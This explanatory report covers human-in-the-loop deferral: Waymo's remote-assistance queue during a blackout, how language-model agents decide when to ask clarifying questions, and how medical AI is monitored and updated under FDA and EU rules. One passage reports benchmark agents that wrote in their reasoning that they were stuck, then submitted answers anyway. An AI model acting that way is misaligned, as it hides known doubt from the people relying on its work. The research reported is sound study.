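On an ordinary day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as traffic cones or a parked lorry, so the requests are spread out over time and a small team can handle them. During a blackout, hundreds of cars have the same reason to request help at the same time.

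Waymo does not publish its numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. If 800 cars each need an answer once every two hours, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, the 400 requests an hour keep an average of 3.3 agents busy. If the requests arrive independently, more than eight are open at once less than 1% of the time, so a team of eight seems generous.

If the lights go out, each car needs an answer after every 12 minutes of driving. With no cars waiting, the 800 cars would send 67 requests a minute, but eight agents can answer only 16, so the queue at first grows by about 50 cars a minute. It stops growing when the cars still driving send only 16 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer every 800 / 16 = 50 minutes, spending 12 of them driving and 38 waiting.

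| Situation | Agents | Driving time between requests | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 8 | 2 hours | about 30 seconds | 3 |
| Blackout | 8 | 12 minutes | 38 minutes | about 610 |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 16 | 12 minutes | 13 minutes | about 420 |
| Blackout, cars ask a fifth as often | 8 | 1 hour | under a minute | about 9 |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet standing still, whereas reducing the requests by four-fifths almost removes the queue.

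A larger fleet can make the problem worse. Independent requests even out as the fleet grows, so ten times as many cars would need only about six times as many agents on an ordinary day. A company that staffed for ordinary days would then have fewer agents per car in a blackout. If the blackout affected all 8,000 cars, each would wait about 71 minutes instead of 38. The SFMTA urges regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's fleet, which is similar to asking for this calculation.

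The real queue was probably more complicated. Waymo's agents also serve other cities, and each is certified to answer only certain kinds of request. Stopped cars can also block each other, and Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed this happening to some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may help a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is waiting for help. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have added to the delays caused by the shortage of agents.

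A long queue matters less if a car can wait somewhere safe. In its reply to Markey, the driverless-truck company Aurora says its trucks must remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. Neither letter shows how well these measures would work in a blackout.

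### Cars that ask less often

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by reducing the number of requests. Its filing describes a new system for marking areas without power, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations at dark traffic signals. Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in these requests, so that staff can act before a long queue forms.

Marking the area means agents don't have to answer the same question for every car at every junction. It changes the information and rules that the cars use, and can be done without retraining a network. Raising the threshold for asking as the queue grows would reduce all requests, including those unrelated to the power cut.

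The disadvantage is that agents will check fewer crossings. Waymo says its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals well and describes the old confirmations as a product of early caution. It has not published how often agents told a car to wait when the software was ready to go. If this almost never happened, the confirmations added delay and little safety, but if it happened once in every few hundred crossings, the new policy would let through errors that agents used to catch.

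### Recalls in late 2026

Further problems have led Waymo to restrict where its cars go. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reported two recalls that each covered all 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police used hand signals. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

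California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless freeway service, calling it an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. If the cars entered the closed lanes without asking for help, these were confident errors that more remote agents would not have prevented. Keeping the cars off freeways avoids the danger without requiring the software to detect its own mistakes, but it does not solve the original problem.

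### Safety claims and critics

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. McNamara's letter says that over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo also says that it is safer than human drivers around school buses, and that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says that the cars meet thousands of school buses a week and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Comparing Waymo's violation rate with that of human drivers would require knowing how many school buses each group met.

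The crash record is important evidence, but it omits incidents that don't involve a crash, such as a car passing a school bus or delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. It also covers the cars and their remote helpers together, so it can support a claim that the service is safe in ordinary conditions, but it can't show how safe the cars would be if no helper answered.

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer, disputes the label "fully autonomous". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that a car that needs to ask a person for help is not really driving autonomously at that moment. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026), Miller replies to critics of the practice that people should treat such partnerships between humans and machines as normal. The dispute is partly about words, but whatever the arrangement is called, its safety depends on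 how good the helpers' answers are and what the car does when it gets no answer.

Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Koopman as calling the stalls during the blackout an "operational management failure", because stopping to ask for help is a common design and Waymo had not prepared for many cars doing so at once. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he asks what should make a company take its cars off the road when it knows they are breaking a traffic rule. Waymo kept operating during Austin's school-bus hours while it worked on a fix. Koopman points out that it could instead have put safety drivers in the cars, who could brake without waiting for the car to ask for help.

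## Language-model agents that stop to ask

A language-model agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, searching files or sending messages. It can ask its user anything, whereas a robotaxi's question to a remote helper has only a few possible answers. The agent's chance of error is harder to estimate because its output is free text, and one task may take dozens of steps. If the agent never asks, it may spend an hour building the wrong thing, but if it asks at every step, it saves its user little work.

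### Measuring doubt in free text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If a user asks when a bridge opened, the model may spread its probability over "In 1932", "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge dates from 1932", which a classifier would count as one answer. The entropy over wordings can therefore be high even though every likely wording gives the same year.

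Entropy summed over a whole answer grows with every token, so long answers look more doubtful than short ones. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common correction, which is to average entropy per token, but warns that this can still miss fluent errors that follow familiar patterns. Long tasks have a similar problem. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each of 50 steps, no single step would look doubtful enough to prompt a question, but the agent has only a 61% chance of finishing without a mistake.

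Engineers can't always see a commercial model's token probabilities. They can run its answer through a second, open model, but this measures the second model's uncertainty, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. They can also ask the first model how confident it is, but Moghaddam and Alipour cite research in which models' stated confidence was far too high.

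Another approach is to put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues developed a version of this called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Use another model to compare them, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
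3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose ten answers about the bridge are all worded differently, but six give 1932, three give 1937 and one gives 1930. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits. If all ten answers gave 1932, the semantic entropy would be 0, even if the bridge had opened in 1937.

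Saketos and colleagues measured how well agreement among 20 answers to the same question tracks accuracy in small open Qwen models. On school maths problems, the share of answers that agreed was close to calibrated for Qwen3-0.6B. On medical exam questions, it was nearly useless. When all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 68%, and below full agreement, accuracy barely varied with the score. Larger models may do better, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) also reports that errors a model repeats confidently remain hard to detect. It finds that token-level and semantic measures fail in different cases, which is a reason to combine them.

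### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and permission

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old customer records. The agent may have three different reasons to ask a question first:

- **The instruction is ambiguous.** "Old" could mean records created before 2020 or customers who have stopped buying.
- **The agent lacks knowledge.** It may not know which database holds the records. It can often find out by searching, and needs to ask only if the search fails.
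- **The action needs permission.** The agent may know exactly which records to delete, but nobody can restore them afterwards.

An agent may be uncertain because a request is ambiguous or because it lacks knowledge, but needing permission is a separate reason to ask. An agent that is 99.9% sure which records the user means still needs approval to delete them, so a rule about the action, rather than an uncertainty estimate, has to trigger that request. The agent may also need to ask a different person for permission than for information, since the colleague who knows where the records are may lack the authority to approve deleting them.

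The measures above can also miss ambiguity. If the model takes "old" to mean "before 2020" in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0 and the agent deletes the wrong records without asking. Moghaddam and Alipour find that methods for estimating a model's uncertainty about its own predictions are much more advanced than those for ambiguous communication.

### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

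Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but their interruptions were less frequent than its questions and rose more slowly with complexity.

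Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, which lasts from when Claude Code starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. The experienced users also let every action run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. New users mostly checked each action in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and stepped in when they saw a problem. The default settings may explain part of the difference, because they require approval until the user turns that requirement off.

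The table shows the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
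| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Access and approval account for 23% of Claude Code's stops, and an uncertainty threshold would not have triggered most of these. Users' interruptions to supply context or a correction probably include cases where Claude Code should have asked but didn't. If such interruptions make up the same share of all interruptions for every user, they occur in about 2% to 3% of turns. The rate of missed questions is probably higher, because users can't interrupt to correct an error they haven't noticed.

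The figures don't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the reasons for asking, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

### What happens when an agent has to ask

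Experiments can test the timing of an agent's questions by hiding information it needs. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) altered 300 programming and database tasks so that each had three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two conflicting instructions. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing detail only if a question targeted one of the gaps. The table gives the results for the database tasks, where a pass means success in at least one of three attempts.

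| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

If every useful question filled a different gap, then at these rates GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per task, Claude Opus 4.6 about four and Gemini 3.1 Pro about six. No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

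The models failed in different ways. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without detecting that they were missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A better uncertainty estimate might help the GPT models, but Claude also needs to act on the doubt it already expresses.

The pass rates are a strict measure of how well the agent asks questions, because it had to fill every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of filling each of four gaps would fill them all only 13% of the time. The simulated colleague also answered "irrelevant question" to anything too vague, whereas a real colleague might have guessed what the agent needed. Vague questions do have drawbacks, though, and *ClarEval* (2026), another test of coding agents, argues that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones.

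In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent read a simulated client's incomplete request, inspected the files, questioned the client and then built the software without further help. Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra completed the most projects, 67%, and the weakest completed 39%. For two of the cheaper models, the share of projects completed varied greatly with the amount of information the researchers gave them.

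| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request and files only | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed throughout the work | 26% | 13% |
| Questions allowed only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered over half of the loss caused by missing information, but the agents stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The saved conversations contain 4,418 questions, or about five per project if they all come from the main comparison.

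Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could keep asking while they coded. Li and colleagues suggest that old assumptions may get mixed up with new answers as the code changes. A stronger model might cope better. Asking early also suits a simulated client who knows all the requirements from the start. In the real conversations behind the projects, 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and almost a third came up later.

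An agent can ask early and still look at the material first. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database task's description but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could read the files before they asked anything. A reasonable policy is therefore to inspect the material, ask about whatever remains unclear, and only then start building.

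The answers can also be wrong, as when the Waymo agent misjudged the school bus. In *SWE-Clar*, a supervisor agent running on the same model as the simulated client checked each of the client's replies before the coding agent saw it. It asked for changes to 561 replies, of which about 300 were wrong. The revisions corrected about 258 of the wrong replies but introduced errors into 16 that had been right.

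### Deferring to experts with a queue

A coding agent can put its questions to the user who gave it the task. A chatbot with thousands of customers may instead have to defer doubtful queries to a few experts, and too many deferrals can produce a backlog like the one in San Francisco. The rule that Saketos and colleagues propose accounts for the queue, but using it also requires knowing how often the model is right at each level of agreement.

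Like Jarrett's mediator, the system finds out whether an answer was right only when it consults an expert, and here it must also wait until the query reaches the front of the queue. The algorithm, called KL-PBD, works as follows:

1. The model answers a query 20 times, and the system finds the share of answers that agree with the most common one.
2. From completed reviews at the same level of agreement, the system calculates the lowest accuracy that is still plausible. If there are no reviews yet, this is 0.
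3. It calculates the cost of deferring, which is the expert's fee plus the expected cost of making the queue longer.
4. It defers the query if

cost of an error × (1 − lowest plausible accuracy) > cost of deferring.

In the main tests, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each query in the queue. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round. Deferring a query therefore always carries a penalty of at least 0.31, so the system accepts any answer whose lowest plausible accuracy is 70% or more. Suppose reviews find the model right 90% of the time at some level of agreement. In a run of 100,000 queries, the lowest plausible accuracy is about 34% after 20 reviews and 75% after 200. The system therefore defers these queries at first, if the queue is short enough, and accepts the model's answers once it has enough evidence. It accepts them sooner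 when the queue is longer.

Using the average accuracy instead of the lowest plausible accuracy would require fewer reviews, but it can fail badly. If experts find the model right in all of the first few reviews at some level, the average is 100%, so the system stops deferring queries at that level and gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues compared the methods by their extra cost over an ideal policy that knows the model's true accuracy at every level of agreement. An extra cost of 100 is equivalent to 100 more wrong answers. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B over 100,000 queries.

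| Method | School maths | Harder maths | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, which needs less evidence to accept an answer | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Uses average accuracy | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Treats agreement as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| KL-PBD+ without regard to the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

KL-PBD+ had the lowest extra cost in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. The original KL-PBD was too cautious on the harder maths, where treating agreement as accuracy worked better. On the medical questions, where agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, learning from reviews made a large difference. Taking the queue into account had little effect on school maths, because the model was right about 95% of the time and rarely needed an expert.

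Even an ideal policy would accept many confident errors. On the medical questions, 21% of Qwen3-4B's answers with full agreement are wrong, so accepting such an answer has an expected cost of 0.21, less than the 0.25 fee for a review. An operator who found that error rate unacceptable would have to set a higher cost for errors.

The system uses the experts' answers to update its estimates of when to trust the model, but doesn't update the model itself. If the operator retrained the model on the reviewed answers, its accuracy at each level of agreement could change, and the system would need new reviews to measure it. Because the simulated experts were always right, the results don't show how much a wrong review would distort the estimates.

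### What a user's answer changes

When a user answers an agent's question, the answer joins the text the model processes for the current task, but the agent may still use it incorrectly. In *SWE-Clar*, even after the client had fully explained a hidden requirement, the models described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases. For another 6% to 8% of all requirements, a model described the requirement correctly but wrote software that failed the test for it.

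An agent can use a person's answer in later tasks only if the product or the user saves it. A team might write in an instruction file that "old customer records" means accounts closed before 2020, and have the agent load the file at the start of each task. This changes what the agent does without changing the model's weights, and the team can edit or delete the instruction. A saved answer can cause new errors, for example if the agent applies the definition to suppliers' records.

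The provider has to train the model further to change its weights. Its terms and the customer's settings determine whether it may use the customer's conversations for this, so a user's correction may not reach the next model. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, but its study does not report using the corrections it counted for this training.

Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask, as Trinh and colleagues found with a 32-billion-parameter model. They gave it 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and passed more of the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The scoring relied on a list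 of gaps that annotators had deliberately created. Real conversations have no such list, so a provider would first have to work out which questions had been worth asking.

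## Monitoring and approving updates to medical AI

Deferring to an expert deals with one doubtful case at a time. A hospital also needs to know whether a model has become less accurate overall, and the manufacturer needs to know when it may release a changed version. Both are hard to determine in medicine, because it can take years to learn whether a prediction was correct and a regulator has usually authorised one particular version of the software.

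### Outcomes that come late or never

The obvious way to detect a decline in a model's performance is to compare its predictions with outcomes. Abroshan and colleagues built models that predict whether a patient with breast cancer will survive for five years, so nobody can fully check a prediction until the five years are up. By then treatment may have improved, in which case a model trained on older records will probably underestimate patients' chances. Abroshan and colleagues cite research in which medical models began to deteriorate as early as a year after deployment.

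Some outcomes are never observed. If a model clears a patient, doctors may do no further tests. If its warning leads to early treatment, the treatment may prevent the illness, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

Without outcomes, engineers can at least test whether the inputs have changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the distribution of one measurement, such as age, in the old and new data. But Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, point out that a shift in a feature that is pure noise changes the data without making the model worse. Retraining after every such shift wastes effort. A model's accuracy may also fall while its inputs stay the same, for example if doctors adopt a new definition of a disease.

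### Estimating accuracy from borrowed labels

Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, estimate accuracy when the data change gradually and new labels are scarce. Their method, IUPM, works like this:

1. It starts with a batch of cases that already have true labels.
2. When an unlabelled batch arrives, it links the new cases to similar ones in the previous batch. It chooses the links that make the total difference between linked cases as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport.
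3. Each new case borrows the labels of the cases it is linked to. The next batch borrows from this one, so the labels pass down a chain.
4. IUPM compares the model's predictions with the borrowed labels to estimate its accuracy.

A new case can have links to several old ones with conflicting labels. IUPM uses these conflicts to measure how uncertain its accuracy estimate is:

uncertainty = average of √(q × (1 − q))

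where q is the share of a case's borrowed labels that match the model's prediction.

Suppose a batch has 100 photographs of skin lesions. For 70 of them, all the borrowed labels match the model's prediction, and for each of the other 30, 80% do, so the estimated accuracy is 94%. Each of the 30 has an uncertainty of 0.4, so the average over the batch is 0.12. Koebler and colleagues request labels when this average exceeds 0.1. They then label half the batch, starting with the most uncertain cases, which here include all 30. If the model was right on only 18 of those 30 and on all the other labelled cases, the estimate falls to 88%. The new labels replace the borrowed ones and are themselves borrowed for later batches.

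These labels correct the estimate of the model's accuracy but don't change the model. Engineers could also use them for retraining, though the labels would be biased towards doubtful cases, like those from the wildlife labelling queue.

### How well the estimates matched

The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in four tests. In the first two, the data were points on a plane that rotated by 2° per step for 100 steps. The other two used images that the researchers distorted over 20 steps.

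| Data | Best method based on the model's confidence | Labels borrowed directly from the first batch | IUPM without new labels | IUPM with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | 35.3 | 23.2 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| Two clusters | 43.5 | 46.7 | 30.4 | 3.3 |
| Rotated handwritten digits | 48.4 | 21.9 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Photographs, average of seven distortions | 6.6 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Borrowing labels directly from the first batch fails when one group has moved to where another group used to be. Borrowing in small steps helps to avoid this, but on the clusters even IUPM's estimate was off by 30 points until it received new labels.

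The tests with points on a plane also included a third dataset. In these tests, IUPM needed 10 to 15 requests over 100 steps, compared with 19 to 35 when cases were chosen at random or by the model's expected error. Since each request covered half a batch, IUPM needed labels for 5% to 7.5% of all cases. When every method made the same number of requests, IUPM's choice of cases gave the smallest error in all nine combinations of dataset and model.

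More requests brought diminishing returns, as these averages over the nine combinations show.

| Uncertainty that triggers a request | Requests per 100 steps | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.3 | 3.6 points |
| 0.16 | 7.7 | 3.1 points |
| 0.12 | 11.0 | 2.3 points |
| 0.10 | 12.7 | 2.2 points |
| 0.08 | 16.7 | 2.1 points |
| 0.04 | 33.0 | 2.0 points |
| 0.02 | 57.0 | 2.2 points |

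Lowering the threshold from 0.16 to 0.12 took about three more requests and reduced the error by 0.8 points. Lowering it from 0.08 to 0.04 took 16 more requests and reduced the error by about 0.1 points.

In one test using a real historical change, Koebler and colleagues trained a model to classify American yearbook portraits from 1930 to 1934 as male or female, then ran it on portraits up to 2013. Its accuracy barely changed until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. One likely reason for the drop is that male students around 1980 wore their hair much as female students had around 1930. IUPM was the only method that detected the drop, but it needed new labels to follow the recovery.

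None of the tests used medical data. IUPM assumes that similar cases in successive batches have similar labels, and its worst-case error grows with every step. If a hospital replaced all its scanners overnight, the data would no longer change gradually, as IUPM requires. A new disease definition could be worse, because the borrowed labels might all agree but be out of date, and IUPM would then request no new labels. Labelling a few random cases each month would help detect this.

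Requests for expert labels also work only if an expert can answer them now, as when a dermatologist labels a photograph. No expert can know today whether a patient will be alive in five years.

### Finding the cause of a decline

Mougan and Nielsen's earlier method monitors models that predict a number, such as a price. It trains an ensemble by bootstrapping, which means each member learns from a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data. The spread of the members' predictions, together with their usual errors, gives an interval around each new prediction. Wider intervals suggest that the model's errors are growing.

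To test this, the researchers sorted each of eight datasets by one feature at a time and trained the model on the middle third. They then checked whether the monitoring signal rose and fell with the model's true error over the whole dataset. Their method followed the error most closely for five of six types of model, mostly by small margins. For the sixth type, random forests, it scored 0.74 and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test scored 0.50, where lower is better, although the researchers describe the two as "on par".

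The method can also suggest why uncertainty has risen. A second model learns to predict the uncertainty from the inputs, and Shapley values then estimate how much each input contributed to that prediction. In a test on house prices, Mougan and Nielsen shifted the living area, the basement area and a column of random noise. The standard tests flagged all three, but the Shapley values gave little weight to the noise and much more to the two areas.

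IUPM estimates how accurate the model is and picks cases for experts to label, while the bootstrap method identifies which input engineers should investigate. If a hospital's alert pointed to one blood test, for instance, staff might discover that the laboratory had changed its units. They could then correct the data feed without retraining the model. But Mougan and Nielsen tested the bootstrap method only on small and medium-sized tables of data, so their results may not apply to models that analyze scans.

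### Approving changes in advance in the US

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices in the United States, including diagnostic software. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so retraining a model three times a year could mean three applications. A law passed in 2022 allows the FDA to authorise some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

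FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan in detail. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and according to its summary, the current edition (FDA, 2025) keeps the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

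The first part describes the planned modifications. The FDA recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient or accepting images from another make of scanner. The plan should specify how often the manufacturer expects to update the model, whether software or people will implement the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

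The second part is the protocol for making and testing each change. It covers four matters:

- how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and keep test data away from training;
- what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or an observed drift, and which parts of the model may change;
- which tests the new version must pass, with the criteria fixed beforehand;
- how the manufacturer will release the update, inform users and monitor the results.

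The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias. It also covers their combined effects, since two updates that are harmless separately may cause problems together.

A plan cannot cover changes to what the device is for. It also cannot cover most changes to the conditions or patients the device is meant for, because the FDA would find the safety of those changes hard to judge in advance. The manufacturer will probably need a new application for a significant change that the plan omits, for one made by a different method from the one in the protocol, and for most changes to the plan itself.

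The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. If a new version fails its tests and the failure cannot be resolved, the plan should require the manufacturer to record the failure and not make the change.

### Retraining a classifier on clinicians' corrections

Suppose a company sells software that classifies photographs of skin lesions and sends doubtful ones to dermatologists. The company's authorised plan allows it to retrain the model after collecting 5,000 new labelled images.

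The company first checks the labels. A dermatologist's correction is an opinion, so the company uses biopsy results where they exist and otherwise asks a second dermatologist who has not seen the model's answer. It adds a random sample of images that the model classified confidently. It also makes sure that no patient appears in both the training and test data.

Engineers cannot look at the locked test set or train on it. The FDA says that test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply training data, so that the model cannot pass by recognising one clinic's camera or lighting. The company compares the new version with both the original device and the latest release. If it compared the new version only with the latest release, small losses in performance, each within the permitted margin, could add up over successive updates.

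The invented results below show why the plan should set criteria for groups of patients as well as for the total.

| Patients | Cancers in the test set | Found by the current version | Found by the retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 360 | 306 (85%) | 324 (90%) |
| Darker skin | 40 | 32 (80%) | 28 (70%) |
| All | 400 | 338 (84.5%) | 352 (88%) |

The retrained version finds 14 more cancers overall but four fewer in patients with darker skin. If the plan does not allow any group's detection rate to fall by more than two percentage points, the company must not release this version.

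With only 40 cancers, though, the drop could be due to chance. The 95% margin of error around the 70% is about 14 percentage points, and the company would need 400 cancers from patients with darker skin to reduce it to 4.5. The plan should therefore set a minimum number of cancers for each group, because the criterion protects nobody if the company decides which groups are too small to count after seeing the results. The company would also have to compare false alarms, since a version can find more cancers by calling more lesions suspicious.

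Suppose the company collects more images of darker skin and retrains the model, and the new version passes all the tests on fresh data. The company could first run the new version alongside the old one, showing clinicians only the old version's answers while engineers compare the two. Next it could release the new version at one clinic, with a notice about what has changed. It would also have to recalibrate the threshold for sending images to dermatologists.

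The company should keep the previous version ready and decide in advance when to restore it, for example when a monthly audit of random cases finds an error rate above a fixed limit. Including this rule in the plan would avoid a dispute during an emergency over whether a rollback counts as an unauthorised change. After a rollback, clinicians would still have to review patients whom the faulty version had cleared.

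### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies medical AI as high-risk when an outside body must assess the device. Three of its articles concern updates and the people who supervise them.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments with clinicians showed that this danger is real.

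Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. In the skin-lesion example, the second dermatologist's independent label serves this purpose.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This exemption serves much the same purpose as the FDA's predetermined change control plan.

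These duties do not apply yet. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Periodic releases or continuous learning

Most of the safeguards in the skin-lesion example rely on a locked model, one that stays fixed between releases. A continuously learning model changes as new data arrive, so it can adapt to a new scanner or patient group within days, while clinics with a locked model may have to wait months for a fix to a known weakness.

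The main difficulty with continuous learning is measuring a model that keeps changing. Suppose a breast-screening clinic reads 1,000 exams a week and, as in the Dutch programme, about seven of them show cancer. If a model catches about 85% of cancers, measuring this rate to within five percentage points takes

1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196 cancers

or 28 weeks of exams. A model that changed every week would have gone through 28 versions by then, and the result would describe none of them in particular. Cancers that appear only between screening rounds would take longer still to count.

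Software could instead run every candidate update on a locked test set and accept only those that pass. This would stop the worst updates, but a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. With 400 cancers in the set, chance alone typically moves the measured detection rate by about 1.8 percentage points. If the results of 50 equally good versions varied independently, the luckiest would score about four points too high. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller, but the developer would still need a regular supply of fresh test cases.

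Wrong corrections do more damage when the model learns from them immediately. Before a periodic release, engineers can find a clinic that has been entering labels in the wrong column and delete its data. A continuously learning model may already have trained on those labels and applied the errors to patients. If each hospital's copy learns separately, there are also fewer local cases for testing each one, and a doctor who changes jobs may find that software with the same name behaves differently at the new hospital.

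The FDA's guidance allows both approaches. The agency will consider plans in which software applies updates automatically, but notes that such plans are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go.

These arguments favor periodic releases for models that read scans or predict slowly developing diseases, because a hospital can't learn quickly enough whether an automatic update did harm. Hospitals can still collect corrections and monitor accuracy continuously, and send more cases to experts as soon as accuracy appears to fall. That gives patients some protection while engineers prepare and test a new version. Continuous learning is easier to justify when outcomes are known quickly and errors do little harm, as with a model that forecasts how many beds a ward will need tomorrow.
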